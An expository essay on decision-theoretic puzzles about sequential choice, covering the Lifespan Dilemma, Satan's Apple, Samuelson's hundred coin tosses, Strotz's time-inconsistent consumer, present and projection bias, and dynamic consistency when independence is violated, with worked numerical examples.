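Most people strongly dislike the final prospect. Someone who prefers the original 80% chance to it must refuse at least one deal. If he preferred every prospect to the one before it and also preferred the first to the last, his preferences would form a cycle like the self-torturer's. In Yudkowsky's story, the agent takes every deal and then pays a penny to get his original prospect back, so a trader could use him as a money pump, repeating the cycle and collecting a penny each time.

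Which deal he should refuse depends on his utilities. Suppose his utility is the number of tens in the tower, which starts at 3 and rises by 1 with each deal, without limit. After about a million deals, one more ten raises his utility by less than a millionth. This is too little to make up for the lost probability of survival, so he stops with a 29% chance of survival. An agent can therefore have unbounded utility and still turn down some of these deals. The being could tempt him again by offering a much longer life for the next small loss of probability, because with unbounded utility there is always a life long enough to make up for the loss. This is why steven0461 and Yudkowsky, in *Lifespan Dilemma*, conclude that rejecting the dilemma seems to require either having bounded utility or no longer maximising expected utility.

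Bounded utility means that no life, however long, is worth more than some fixed amount. Suppose the limit is 100 and the original life is worth 50. With a 0.8 chance of survival, the original prospect has an expected utility of 0.8 × 50 = 40. An agent who accepts only improvements will never let his chance of survival fall below 40%, because even a life worth 100 would then have an expected utility of less than 40. If each deal cuts his chance of survival by one part in a million, he accepts fewer than 700,000 deals. He also refuses every further deal once his life is worth 99.9999 or more, because no possible gain would outweigh the one-in-a-million loss.

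Requiring utility to be bounded has its own drawback. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) describe a man, Methuselah, who wants a longer life. For any chance, however small, there is some extension of his life long enough that he prefers that chance of it to a certain dollar. They find his preferences perfectly coherent. But for a one-in-a-million chance of an extension to be worth more than a dollar to him, the extension itself must be worth more than a million times as much as the dollar. The same reasoning applies to every smaller chance, so his utilities can't have an upper limit. A theory that requires bounded utility therefore implies that he is irrational, and the only ground for that verdict may be that he gets into trouble in cases like these.

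If the offers never stop, there is no best number to accept, even for the agent who welcomed 2.3 billion deals. Each acceptance still looks like an improvement, but his chance of survival tends to zero as he accepts more, and it is zero if he accepts forever.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues begin with a simple endless series of offers. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. When he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and so on. He makes the mistake of myopic choice and accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell while the days he is owed in Heaven pile up.

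They then describe a case in which the chooser can avoid that mistake and still end up with a bad outcome. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, one for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may take any slices she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as she can. Satan points out that she should take the first slice whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more is harmless. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra slice. He says the same about every other slice, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

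Suppose first that Eve chooses all her slices at once. Satan's argument relies on the principle that if one option is better whatever else she does, her overall choice should include it. This is sound when there are finitely many overall choices, because at least one must be best, and any choice that left out the better option could be improved by adding it. But Eve has no best overall choice, because taking all the slices is bad and any finite selection could be improved by adding a slice. If each slice is half of what remains, the first ten give her 99.9% of the apple and the first twenty give her 99.9999%. She should take some large finite number of slices, but no fact about the apple determines which number.

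Suppose she decides about one slice after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. She might plan to take the first million and stop. But when she comes to the next slice, taking one more still won't get her expelled. If she is certain that her choice now won't affect her later choices, she does better to take it. The same is true at every slice. Backward induction can't help, because there is no last slice to start from. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in these circumstances rationality requires Eve to take every slice and so lose the Garden.

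They try to make this less shocking by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides whether she takes one particular slice. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he serves her best by recommending slice 37. Every adviser correctly reasons this way, so Eve takes every slice and is expelled.

If Eve can bind herself, she can commit irrevocably at the start to taking the first million slices and no others, which leaves her no later decisions to make. This lets her carry out a good plan, but there is still no best plan, because she could always have committed to one more slice. Ulysses needed ropes because he expected the Sirens to distort his values, whereas Eve needs to bind herself even though her values never change and she reasons correctly throughout.

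The binding also has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues, in a footnote crediting the philosopher Jamie Dreier, consider an Eve who has resolved to refuse every further slice but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each. Over infinitely many slices, she will lapse infinitely often with probability 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that an Eve who can't bind herself loses the Garden because of that inability, not because she is irrational. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the general claim behind this defence, that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* traces the trouble to a jump at infinity. Eve's situation keeps improving as she takes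 more slices, but taking all of them is far worse than the value those improvements approach. The paper compares her predicament to having intransitive preferences and finds that she is open to a money pump, although none of her preferences is obviously defective.

The problem arises only because the number of slices is infinite. If there were a billion slices, and Eve were expelled only for taking them all, her best plan would be to take all but one. She would carry out this plan, because at the last slice she would see that taking it meant expulsion.

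### A hundred coin tosses

The smoker accepts each cigarette but rejects the total. The economist Paul Samuelson describes the opposite pattern in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). At lunch, he offered his colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would pay $200 if they won and cost them $100 if they lost. One refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but he was willing to make a hundred such bets.

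His expected gain from the hundred tosses is $5,000, and he is unlikely to lose money. If he wins *w* tosses, his total is 200*w* − 100(100 − *w*) = 300*w* − 10,000 dollars, so he loses money only if he wins 33 or fewer. With a fair coin, the probability of that is about 0.00044, or 1 in 2,300. The chance of losing more than $1,000 is about 1 in 62,000.

Samuelson thought his colleague had committed a fallacy. More tosses make a loss less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000, and someone who maximises expected utility has to weigh the size of a loss as well as its probability. Samuelson's proof assumes that the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Before the last toss, he could be anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer than he is now.

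1. Suppose he has made 99 bets. Whatever he has won or lost, his wealth is in this range, so he would rather not make the hundredth. Ninety-nine bets are therefore better for him than a hundred.
2. After 98 bets he would refuse the next one for the same reason, so 98 are better than 99.
3. Repeating the step down to the first toss shows that no bets are better than one, one is better than two, and so on. He should therefore prefer no bets to a hundred.

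The proof is valid, but it relies heavily on the assumption about wealth. One utility function that satisfies it is −e^(−0.005*x*), where *x* is wealth in dollars. At every level of wealth, a single bet multiplies expected utility by ½(e^−1 + e^0.5) ≈ 1.008, and a hundred bets multiply it by about 2.3. Because utility is negative, these increases in magnitude lower it, so someone with this utility function would refuse both the single bet and the series. But he would also refuse an even chance of losing $140 or winning a billion dollars, and few people are that cautious.

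The colleague's own explanation suggests different utilities. Suppose he measures the result from his present wealth and gives each dollar lost 2.5 times the weight of a dollar gained. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets give him a quarter chance of +$400, a half chance of +$100 and a quarter chance of −$200, which is worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he accepts. A hundred bets are worth nearly 5,000. He is still maximising expected utility, but the proof does not apply to him because he would refuse a single bet only while his wealth is within about $33 of where he started.

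Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, challenged the common view that accepting such a series must be a fallacy, and gave examples in which someone who maximises expected utility refuses one bet but accepts enough of them together. A later paper, *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers with decreasing absolute risk aversion*, defends Samuelson's conclusion for people who grow more willing to take a risk of a given size as they get richer. It finds that such people need more wealth to accept more bets, so anyone too poor to accept one is too poor to accept a hundred. The colleague with the 2.5 weighting isn't such a person, because he would accept the bet if he were a little poorer but refuses it at his present wealth.

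His preference for the hundred bets can therefore be coherent, but only if he measures the whole series from a single starting point. If he resets that point before each toss, every toss is again worth −25 to him. He would then refuse all hundred bets if they were offered one at a time, even though he wanted the series as a whole.

### Four different causes

| Series | Cause of the trouble | What would remove it |
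|---|---|---|
| The self-torturer | Cyclic preferences | Preferences on which some step isn't worth its price |
| The Lifespan Dilemma | Unbounded utility | An upper limit on how good a life can be |
| Satan's Apple | No best plan | Binding oneself to some large finite number |
| The hundred coin tosses | Judging bets singly | Measuring the series from one starting point |

The remedy for the self-torturer's cyclic preferences assumes that they are a fault, but Tenenbaum and Raffman deny this. They would leave his preferences alone and require only that he stop at an acceptable point.

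The cause of the problem in the Lifespan Dilemma depends on the details. An agent who takes every deal and then pays to undo them has cyclic preferences, whether or not her utilities are bounded. If the offers never end, an agent with unbounded utility has no best plan, like Eve. To find the cause in a new case, one can ask whether the series has a last offer, and whether the agent prefers the final result to the starting point when she compares them directly. If she prefers the final result but still refuses the offers one by one, she is probably judging each offer on its own. If she accepts each offer but would pay to return to the start, her preferences are cyclic, and promising to consider the whole series isn't enough to determine where she should stop.

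## Tastes that change between planning and acting

Eve loses the Garden although her values never change. Strotz's consumer has a more ordinary problem. He departs from his spending plan because, as time passes, he gives the same days different weights.

Strotz gives him a fixed stock to consume over a period of time. At date τ he ranks plans by the sum

U_τ = Σ λ(t − τ) u(C(t)),

taken over all dates t. C(t) is what he consumes at date t, u(C(t)) is the satisfaction he gets from it then, and λ(t − τ) is the weight he gives that satisfaction at date τ. The weight on the present, λ(0), is 1. Strotz works in continuous time, with an integral in place of the sum, but separate dates are easier to follow.

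Suppose a consumer has $84 to spend over three days. His satisfaction each day is the natural logarithm of what he spends, and his weights are 1 for today, ½ for tomorrow and ½ for the day after. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so he plans to spend $42, $21 and $21. On the first day he spends the $42 as planned. On the second day, the weights are now 1 for that day and ½ for the third, so he divides the remaining $42 two to one, spending $28 and leaving $14 for the third day.

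The planner's weights depend on how far away a day is, not on which day it is. Strotz's example is champagne that the planner will drink on 26 September. If he values it highly because that is his birthday, his enthusiasm won't grow as the date approaches, and the model can include this by letting u differ from date to date. If he gives the champagne little weight in spring because September is far away, the weight will probably rise as September gets closer, and only this kind of discounting can upset his plans.

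### Why only exponential weights keep a plan intact

Strotz proved that a consumer who reconsiders his plan at every date will always confirm it only if λ is exponential, meaning that the weight falls by the same proportion with each further day of delay. In the proof, Strotz compared the trade-offs the consumer would make between two neighbouring dates when looking at them from different distances.

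1. In the best plan made at date τ, a little extra spending must be worth the same at every date, or he could improve the plan by moving money. For dates t and t + 1 this means λ(t − τ) u′(C(t)) = λ(t + 1 − τ) u′(C(t + 1)), where u′ is the extra satisfaction per extra dollar.
2. Rearranging gives u′(C(t)) / u′(C(t + 1)) = λ(t + 1 − τ) / λ(t − τ).
3. Suppose he reviews the plan at a later date τ′ and still finds it best. The same equation must then hold with τ′ in place of τ. The left side hasn't changed, because it depends only on the spending he planned.
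4. The two right sides must therefore be equal. They compare the same pair of dates from different distances, so the ratio λ(s + 1) / λ(s) must be the same for every distance s. Call this ratio k.
5. Since λ(0) = 1, it follows that λ(1) = k, λ(2) = k², and in general λ(s) = k^s.

Exponential weights are also sufficient. When a day passes, every future weight is divided by k, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the consumer would plan to spend $48, $24 and $12. The next day he would still want to divide the remaining $36 two to one.

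Under the theorem, even someone who cares very little about next month can keep to all his plans if he discounts at a constant rate. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, states more generally that the weight date s receives at date t must have the form σ(s)/σ(t). The function σ can take any positive values, so particular dates, such as birthdays, can count for more than others. As t advances, every future weight changes by the same factor. Exponential discounting is the only case that meets this condition and in which the weight depends only on the distance between s and t.

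### Present bias

Strotz saw no reason why people should naturally discount at a constant rate. He supposed that most are born overvaluing the near future and that their upbringing teaches them to plan more consistently. As an example of this overvaluing, he mentioned that the United States Army offered volunteers a furlough starting the day they enlisted. He thought the offer attracted men who wanted the security of army life, but not right away.

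The usual model of this tendency gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Here δ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and β further reduces the weight of every later period. The weights are exponential if β is 1, and the agent has present bias if β is less than 1. The man with $84 has β = ½ and δ = 1.

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate present bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect nearly everyone asked in February to choose the seven hours, but most people to put the work off when 1 April comes. If δ is 1, both jobs are multiplied by β in February, so the shorter one looks better. On 1 April only the later job is multiplied by β, so anyone whose β is below 7/8, or 0.875, will delay.

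### Four Saturdays at the cinema

O'Donoghue and Rabin's best-known example shows that understanding one's own present bias can leave a person worse off. A viewer has a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films, in order, are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her on the day she sees them. She has β = ½ and δ = 1, so any film she has to wait for counts for half its value.

A viewer without present bias would wait for the last film and get 13. The table compares what the naive and sophisticated viewers expect to gain by waiting.

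| Saturday | Value of going today | Naive viewer's value of waiting | Sophisticated viewer's value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |
| Second | 5 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | ½ × 8 = 4 |
| Third | 8 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 |
| Fourth | 13 | none left | none left |

The naive viewer always expects to hold out for the last film. She waits twice, but on the third Saturday she prefers 8 now to 6.5 for waiting, so she goes.

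The sophisticated viewer works backwards. She sees that she would give in on the third Saturday, so waiting on the second would get her only the film worth 8, which then counts as 4. She would instead go on the second Saturday, for 5. Waiting on the first would therefore get her only the film worth 5, which counts as 2.5, so she goes on the first Saturday and gets 3.

The sophisticated viewer's forecast is correct, but the naive viewer's mistaken forecast gives the naive viewer a reason to wait. On the first Saturday the sophisticated viewer would still rather see the third or fourth film than the first, but she knows she wouldn't wait past the second Saturday to see either. A coupon valid only on the last Saturday would therefore be worth more to her than one valid on all four.

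Even a slight bias can cause a large loss in this way. Suppose β is 0.9 and there are fifty Saturdays, with each film worth 10% more than the one before. The sophisticated viewer knows that if she waits, she will go the following week. She values the next film at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the present one, so she goes on the first Saturday, even though the last film is worth about 107 times as much as the first. The naive viewer waits until the forty-ninth Saturday and sees a film worth about 97 times as much as the first.

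Foresight has the opposite effect when the sacrifice is immediate and the reward comes later. O'Donoghue and Rabin keep the same four films, but now the viewer has to skip one to write a report, which is worth the same whenever she writes it. Without present bias, she would skip the film worth 3. The naive viewer puts the report off each week because she counts next week's film at only half its value, and she ends up missing the film worth 13. The sophisticated viewer realises that if she hasn't written the report by the third Saturday, she will put it off again and miss the last film. On the second Saturday she compares missing 5 now with half of 13 and writes the report, which leaves her 8 better off than the naive viewer.

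In both cases, sophisticated people expect their later selves to behave badly, so they never act later than naive people with the same preferences. This pessimism helps them with chores but hurts them with treats, and it can even make them do a chore too soon. In another example, a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The three days are worth 9, 10 and 5 to him overall, counting the quality of the paper and the televised sport he would miss. A sophisticated student with β = ½ knows that on Saturday he would put the work off, so he writes the paper on Friday. A naive student would leave it until Sunday.

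O'Donoghue and Rabin compare these results from an imaginary earlier date at which all the days carry the same weight. They also doubt that people are wholly naive or wholly sophisticated. Some people join Christmas savings clubs to control their later spending, which would make no sense if they expected to behave well without them. But people also keep failing to give up smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. The disaster over fifty Saturdays requires a viewer who traces her own lapses back through forty-nine weeks, which few people are likely to do. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, argues that models of this kind assume too much quick and effortless deliberation. He thinks the evidence of the past three decades better supports a model in which automatic impulses compete with slower reasoning.

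### Strotz's solution and Pollak's correction

Strotz offers a formula for finding the best plan that a consumer who can't bind himself will actually follow. The consumer should replace his true weights with exponential ones that start to fall at the same rate, so that ln k = λ′(0), the rate of change of λ at the present moment. He should then choose the best plan under these new weights.

The formula looks plausible because a consumer with exponential weights carries out his plans. For the man with $84, whose weights halve between today and tomorrow, the nearest exponential weights are 1, ½ and ¼, which give a plan of $48, $24 and $12. He would follow this plan, because on the second day he divides whatever is left two to one.

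But it isn't the best plan he would follow. If he spends *c* today, the other two days will get two thirds and one third of the remaining 84 − *c*. By today's weights, the total is

ln *c* + ½ ln(⅔(84 − *c*)) + ½ ln(⅓(84 − *c*)) = ln *c* + ln(84 − *c*) + a constant.

This is highest at *c* = 42, so he should spend $42, $28 and $14. By his first-day utilities, this plan is worth 6.72 and Strotz's 6.70. Strotz's derivation lets the consumer rearrange his spending within a very short interval but fixes the total he spends in it, so it leaves out the possibility that he would do better to save more for later.

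The economist Robert Pollak corrected Strotz's solution in 1968. Encarnacion's *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem* describes Pollak's method, which applies backward induction to the dates at which the consumer can reconsider, and then lets the number of dates grow without limit. With logarithmic utility, this gives exactly the path that a naive consumer would follow, which differs from the path given by Strotz's formula.

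In the three-day example, the naive consumer also spends $42, $28 and $14. The sophisticated consumer knows that he will divide the remainder two to one instead of equally. This changes only the constant in the sum, so he likes his prospects less but has no reason to change what he spends today.

Encarnacion accepts neither solution. He objects that Pollak's consumer can rely on his later choices only if something constrains them, which would amount to precommitment. But the man with $84 can predict without any constraint that he will divide the remainder two to one, because he will want to. Encarnacion would instead choose exponential weights that give the present the same share of the total as the original weights do. Here that share is one half, so k is about 0.618 and the plan is roughly $42, $26 and $16. On the second day, however, the man's true weights would still lead him to spend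 $28 rather than the planned $26. The plan works only for someone who has come to discount at the new rate, and who would therefore have no conflict with his later self.

Backward reasoning can also run into difficulties. If a later self is indifferent between two options, the earlier self may need to know which one the later self will choose. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, show that Strotz's model may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices, and they propose an approximation that no evidence about choices could distinguish from it. Many later writers treat the problem as a game between successive selves and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each self does what is best for him given what the later ones will do. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that a proper solution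 must satisfy a stricter condition than subgame perfection.

### Who saves more?

A present-biased person who comes to understand his bias may save more or less, depending on how strongly he dislikes uneven spending over time. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) prove this in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* for the utility function u(*c*) = *c*^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ), where a higher θ means a stronger dislike of uneven spending and θ = 1 is logarithmic utility. The sophisticated agent, who understands his bias, saves a larger share of his wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1. The result holds for any positive discount weights, including those of someone biased towards the future.

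For the man with $84, the amounts he saves on the first day are as follows.

| θ | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | $28.00 | $26.07 |
| 1 | $42.00 | $42.00 |
| 2 | $49.21 | $49.51 |

The sophisticated man knows that he will divide his savings in a way he now dislikes. He has a reason to save less, because each dollar he saves will do less good than it could, and a reason to save more, because the later days will be less well provided for. These two effects cancel out when θ = 1. Teaching people about their own bias would therefore raise their savings only if θ is above 1, and in this example by just 30 cents.

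Groneck and colleagues also find that the result fails when people face risky wages or limits on borrowing. The share of wealth that a later self spends then depends on how much he inherits from the earlier self, so a sophisticated saver can influence that share through the amount he leaves, while a naive saver doesn't realise there is anything to influence.

### Tastes that a person's own choices change

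The potential addict knew exactly how the first dose would change his tastes. People who take up a habit rarely know this so precisely.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. A hungry person knows that she will be less hungry after lunch, but she still plans her evening meal as if she would be hungrier than she will be. Her predicted utility lies between what she will really feel and what she would feel in her present state. The simplest formula of this kind is a weighted average:

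predicted utility of *c* = (1 − α) × u(*c*, future state) + α × u(*c*, present state).

She predicts her future tastes correctly if α is 0 and expects her current tastes to persist if α is 1. Values between 0 and 1 represent projection bias.

Looking ahead protects the potential addict only if he predicts his later tastes accurately enough, and even a modest bias could lead him into addiction. Before he tries the drug, stopping is better than continuing by 7 − 0 = 7. Afterwards it is worse by 6 − 4 = 2. If the two sets of utilities share a scale, which the formula requires but the original example didn't, he predicts that stopping will be better by −2(1 − α) + 7α = 9α − 2. This is positive if α is above 2/9, so he takes the drug expecting to stop.

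In Loewenstein and colleagues' account of addiction, people underestimate both how much a drug will harm their later well-being and how much they will come to want it. The same bias distorts their attempts to stop. A smoker with a strong craving overestimates how much he will want cigarettes in the future, so quitting looks hopeless. When the craving is weak, he underestimates how much he will want them and tries to quit, but can't keep it up. Other habits follow a similar pattern. Someone who raises her standard of living underestimates how used to it she will get, so she spends too much early on and later wants to work harder than she had planned so that she can maintain it.

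Loewenstein and colleagues report a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that separates present hunger from future hunger. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. They also made the choice at one of these two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar.

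| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 56% |
| Full when choosing | 42% | 26% |

The workers took some account of how hungry they would be, since the figures in the left-hand column are higher by 22 and 16 percentage points. But their hunger at the time of choosing made a difference of 36 and 30 points, although that hunger would be long gone when the snack arrived. Everyone feels hunger come and go daily, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the error.

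People also misjudge how much they will value something once they own it. Loewenstein and Adler (1995) showed students a mug and asked what price they would want for it if it were theirs. At Carnegie Mellon University, 14 students predicted an average of $3.73 but asked for $5.40 once they had the mug. At the University of Pittsburgh, 22 students predicted $3.27 and asked for $4.56. The groups were small, and the students had no incentive to predict accurately. A second study gave participants an incentive by making their stated price binding if they won a mug on a coin toss, and they still set it too low.

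### Catching a change of mind

The snack and mug experiments show that people mispredict their tastes, but testing for present bias requires the same person to make the same choice once in advance and again when the moment comes. Spending records alone may not reveal present bias. The man who spends $42, $28 and $14 has changed his mind about the last two days, but someone with fixed weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓ would spend the same amounts without ever changing his mind. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) shows that a person with changing tastes can spend the same amounts as someone with fixed tastes under a wider range of preferences than the logarithmic ones.

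In 2015 the economists Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger reported an experiment in which students divided tedious work between two dates a week apart. The work was transcribing blurred Greek letters and playing a version of Tetris. The students divided it once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The exchange rate varied, so avoiding one task on the earlier date could mean doing more or less than one on the later date. A random draw picked the decision they had to carry out, which gave them a reason to take each one seriously.

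When the earlier date arrived, the students assigned less work to it than they had in advance. The estimated β was about 0.9, so they weighed a task today about 11% more heavily than the same task later. A companion study with monetary payments found a β of about 0.97, or almost no bias. The difference makes sense because people experience the unpleasantness of work as they do it, but don't have to spend money the day they receive it.

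A student might also reduce the day's work because he is unexpectedly tired or busy, which would be new information rather than a change of taste. Such surprises should make some students do more than they planned and others less. They could explain a general shift towards postponing work only if students tend to underestimate how busy they will be.

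## Attitudes to risk and regret that break a plan without any change of taste

The students who cut their workload when the day arrived had changed how much weight they gave that day. Other people abandon a plan because of how they compare risks, or because they judge an option by what else they could have had. They still value every outcome exactly as before and have learned nothing that the plan didn't allow for.

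### Three thousand dollars halfway through

Many people would rather have $3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of $4,000. Many of them would also rather have a 20% chance of $4,000 than a 25% chance of $3,000. Each preference looks reasonable by itself. Taking the certain $3,000 removes any risk of getting nothing. In the second choice, both options will probably pay nothing, so the bigger prize seems worth a slightly smaller chance. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect because dividing both probabilities in the first choice by four gives those in the second.

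No utilities fit both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference means u($3,000) exceeds 0.8 × u($4,000). The second means 0.2 × u($4,000) exceeds 0.25 × u($3,000). Multiplying both sides by four shows that 0.8 × u($4,000) exceeds u($3,000), which contradicts the first.

These preferences violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. Here the third prospect is getting nothing, and it makes up 75% of each mixture.

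Suppose a player with these preferences faces a tree that begins with a chance node. With probability 0.75 she gets nothing and the game ends. With probability 0.25 she reaches a choice node, where she can take $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000.

| Plan | Prospect at the start | Prospect at the choice node |
|---|---|---|
| Take the money | 25% chance of $3,000 | $3,000 for certain |
| Gamble | 20% chance of $4,000 | 80% chance of $4,000 |

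At the start she prefers the plan of gambling if she survives the draw. If she does survive, she prefers the $3,000 and drops the plan. She learns nothing unexpected by surviving, since the plan only covered what to do in that case. Her ranking of prospects hasn't changed either. From the beginning, she ranked the two prospects in the middle column one way and the two in the right-hand column the other way.

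An older puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais causes the same trouble. Lotito describes how Howard Raiffa turned it into a staged decision in 1968. A player draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, she gets a prize fixed in advance. If it is white, she chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

If the orange prize is also $1 million, planning to take the safe option guarantees her $1 million, while planning to gamble gives her an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people prefer the guarantee. If the orange prize is nothing, the safe plan gives her an 11% chance of $1 million and the gamble a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people prefer the gamble. But once she has drawn a white ball, she faces the same two options in both versions. If she planned as most people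 would, she will break her plan in one version, whichever option she then prefers.

Raiffa asked whether a person's choice after drawing a white ball should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether it should change if she had to announce it before the draw. Someone who answers no to both questions must plan the same choice in both versions of the problem, and so must give up the usual pair of preferences.

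### Charging for the switch

A trader can make money from the player's reversal. Suppose she starts with a ticket that pays $3,000 if she survives the draw, and that $10 is too little to change her preferences. For $10, the trader offers to swap her ticket for one that gives her an 80% chance of $4,000 if she survives. She accepts, because she prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If she survives, he offers to swap the new ticket for $3,000 in return for another $10, and she accepts again. She ends up with $2,980, when keeping her first ticket would have given her $3,000. If she loses the draw, she has lost the $10 she paid for the first swap.

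That scheme works on a naive player, but a sophisticated one foresees the second swap and refuses the first. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a scheme that takes money from her too. She starts with the ticket for the gamble and knows that, if she survives, the trader will offer her $3,000 for it without a fee. Before the draw, he offers to cancel that later offer for $10. She predicts that she would accept the $3,000, so keeping the offer open gives her a 25% chance of $3,000. She prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, even after paying $10, so she pays him to cancel. Whatever the outcome, she is $10 poorer than if she had kept her ticket, paid nothing and refused the swap.

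### Three principles that lead to independence

Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that such conflicts affect everyone who violates independence, and Edward McClennen reconstructed the argument two years later. It combines the principles of dynamic consistency, separability, and judging plans by their prospects, which means choosing among the plans in a tree as one would choose among the prospects they offer.

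Suppose the player prefers A to B. In a decision tree, she reaches a node where she chooses between them with probability *p*, and otherwise she gets Q.

1. If she faced the choice between A and B with no history, she would choose A. By separability, she must choose A at the node too.
2. Suppose she could choose the plan to take B at the start. By dynamic consistency, she could then still choose B at the node, which step 1 rules out. She must therefore choose the plan to take A.
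3. She judges plans by their prospects. She must therefore prefer a chance *p* of A and otherwise Q to a chance *p* of B and otherwise Q.

The reasoning works for any A, B, Q and *p* above zero, so her preferences satisfy independence. If she also ranks all prospects consistently and her preferences have no sudden jumps, she maximises expected utility. Someone with common-ratio preferences has to give up at least one of the three principles.

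| Way of choosing | What it gives up | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The common-ratio preferences | Plans and makes the same choice |
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | Plans to gamble, then takes the $3,000 |
| Sophisticated | Judging plans by their prospects | Plans to take the $3,000, and does |
| Resolute | Separability | Plans to gamble, and does |

The sophisticated player rejects the plan with the better prospect because she wouldn't complete it. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, classifies her as dynamically inconsistent because what she does in the tree differs from what she would pick from a menu of whole plans. Under the definition used here, she is consistent because she carries out the plan she adopts. Her behaviour and the prospect she gives up are the same under either definition.

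The first principle also treats a 25% chance of an 80% chance as a 20% chance, an assumption the economist Uzi Segal proposed to drop. Someone who doesn't multiply the probabilities can prefer the $3,000 throughout the tree and still choose a 20% chance of $4,000 when it is offered as a single lottery. Etchart-Vincent finds this solution hard to fault as a standard of rationality, and people often do fail to multiply, but it makes large decision trees awkward to calculate.

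### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up separability. He argues that for people who violate independence, a risk they have run and escaped is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and can still affect how they value what remains. His player therefore still counts the 75% chance of nothing when she reaches the choice node. She compares a 20% chance of $4,000 with a 25% chance of $3,000, still prefers the former, and gambles as she planned. She may pay the trader for the first swap, which gets her the gamble she prefers, but she has no reason to pay him to swap back or to cancel his later offer.

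In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This violates independence, which implies that she should be indifferent between all three options. She tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat for certain, and asks her to toss again.

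If only the options ahead mattered, the mother would have to agree to another toss, and to another after each one, so neither child would ever get the treat. She refuses because the boy has already had his chance, and few people would call her irrational.

Critics object that this lets the past govern her choice. A second player who reached the choice node without going through the draw would take the $3,000, while Machina's player gambles. Both have the same tastes and the same two options, and the 75% risk can no longer harm either of them. Gustafsson similarly objects to caring about whether one could have had something better, and compares it to worrying about sunk costs.

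Machina answers that the objection is circular. The player's preferences weren't separable to begin with, because what she would get in one event affected how much she valued her options in another. Telling her to ignore the rest of the tree once she reaches the node imposes the separability she rejected. Similarly, no one tells a person who wants a light dinner after a large lunch to disregard the lunch because it is over.

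But the lunch affects dinner through the state it leaves her in, and it is less clear what lasting effect an escaped risk has. In the mother's case, the effect is a fair result. If she cares about fairness, "she gets the treat after winning a fair toss" and "she gets the treat because her mother gave it to her" are different outcomes. A second toss would add no fairness, and once the outcomes include this difference, the mother's preferences needn't violate independence. The example therefore supports her refusal to toss again more strongly than it supports Machina's general claim, because a player who cares only about money can't appeal to a difference like this.

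His player also has to decide where her decision tree begins. If it begins with the draw, she gambles, and if it begins at the choice node, she takes the $3,000. Everyone has escaped many earlier risks, so she needs a reason to count this one and not the others.

### Foresight about adjusted preferences

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) argues that a person can combine the sophisticated player's foresight with preferences that adjust to her plan, an approach he calls "wise choice".

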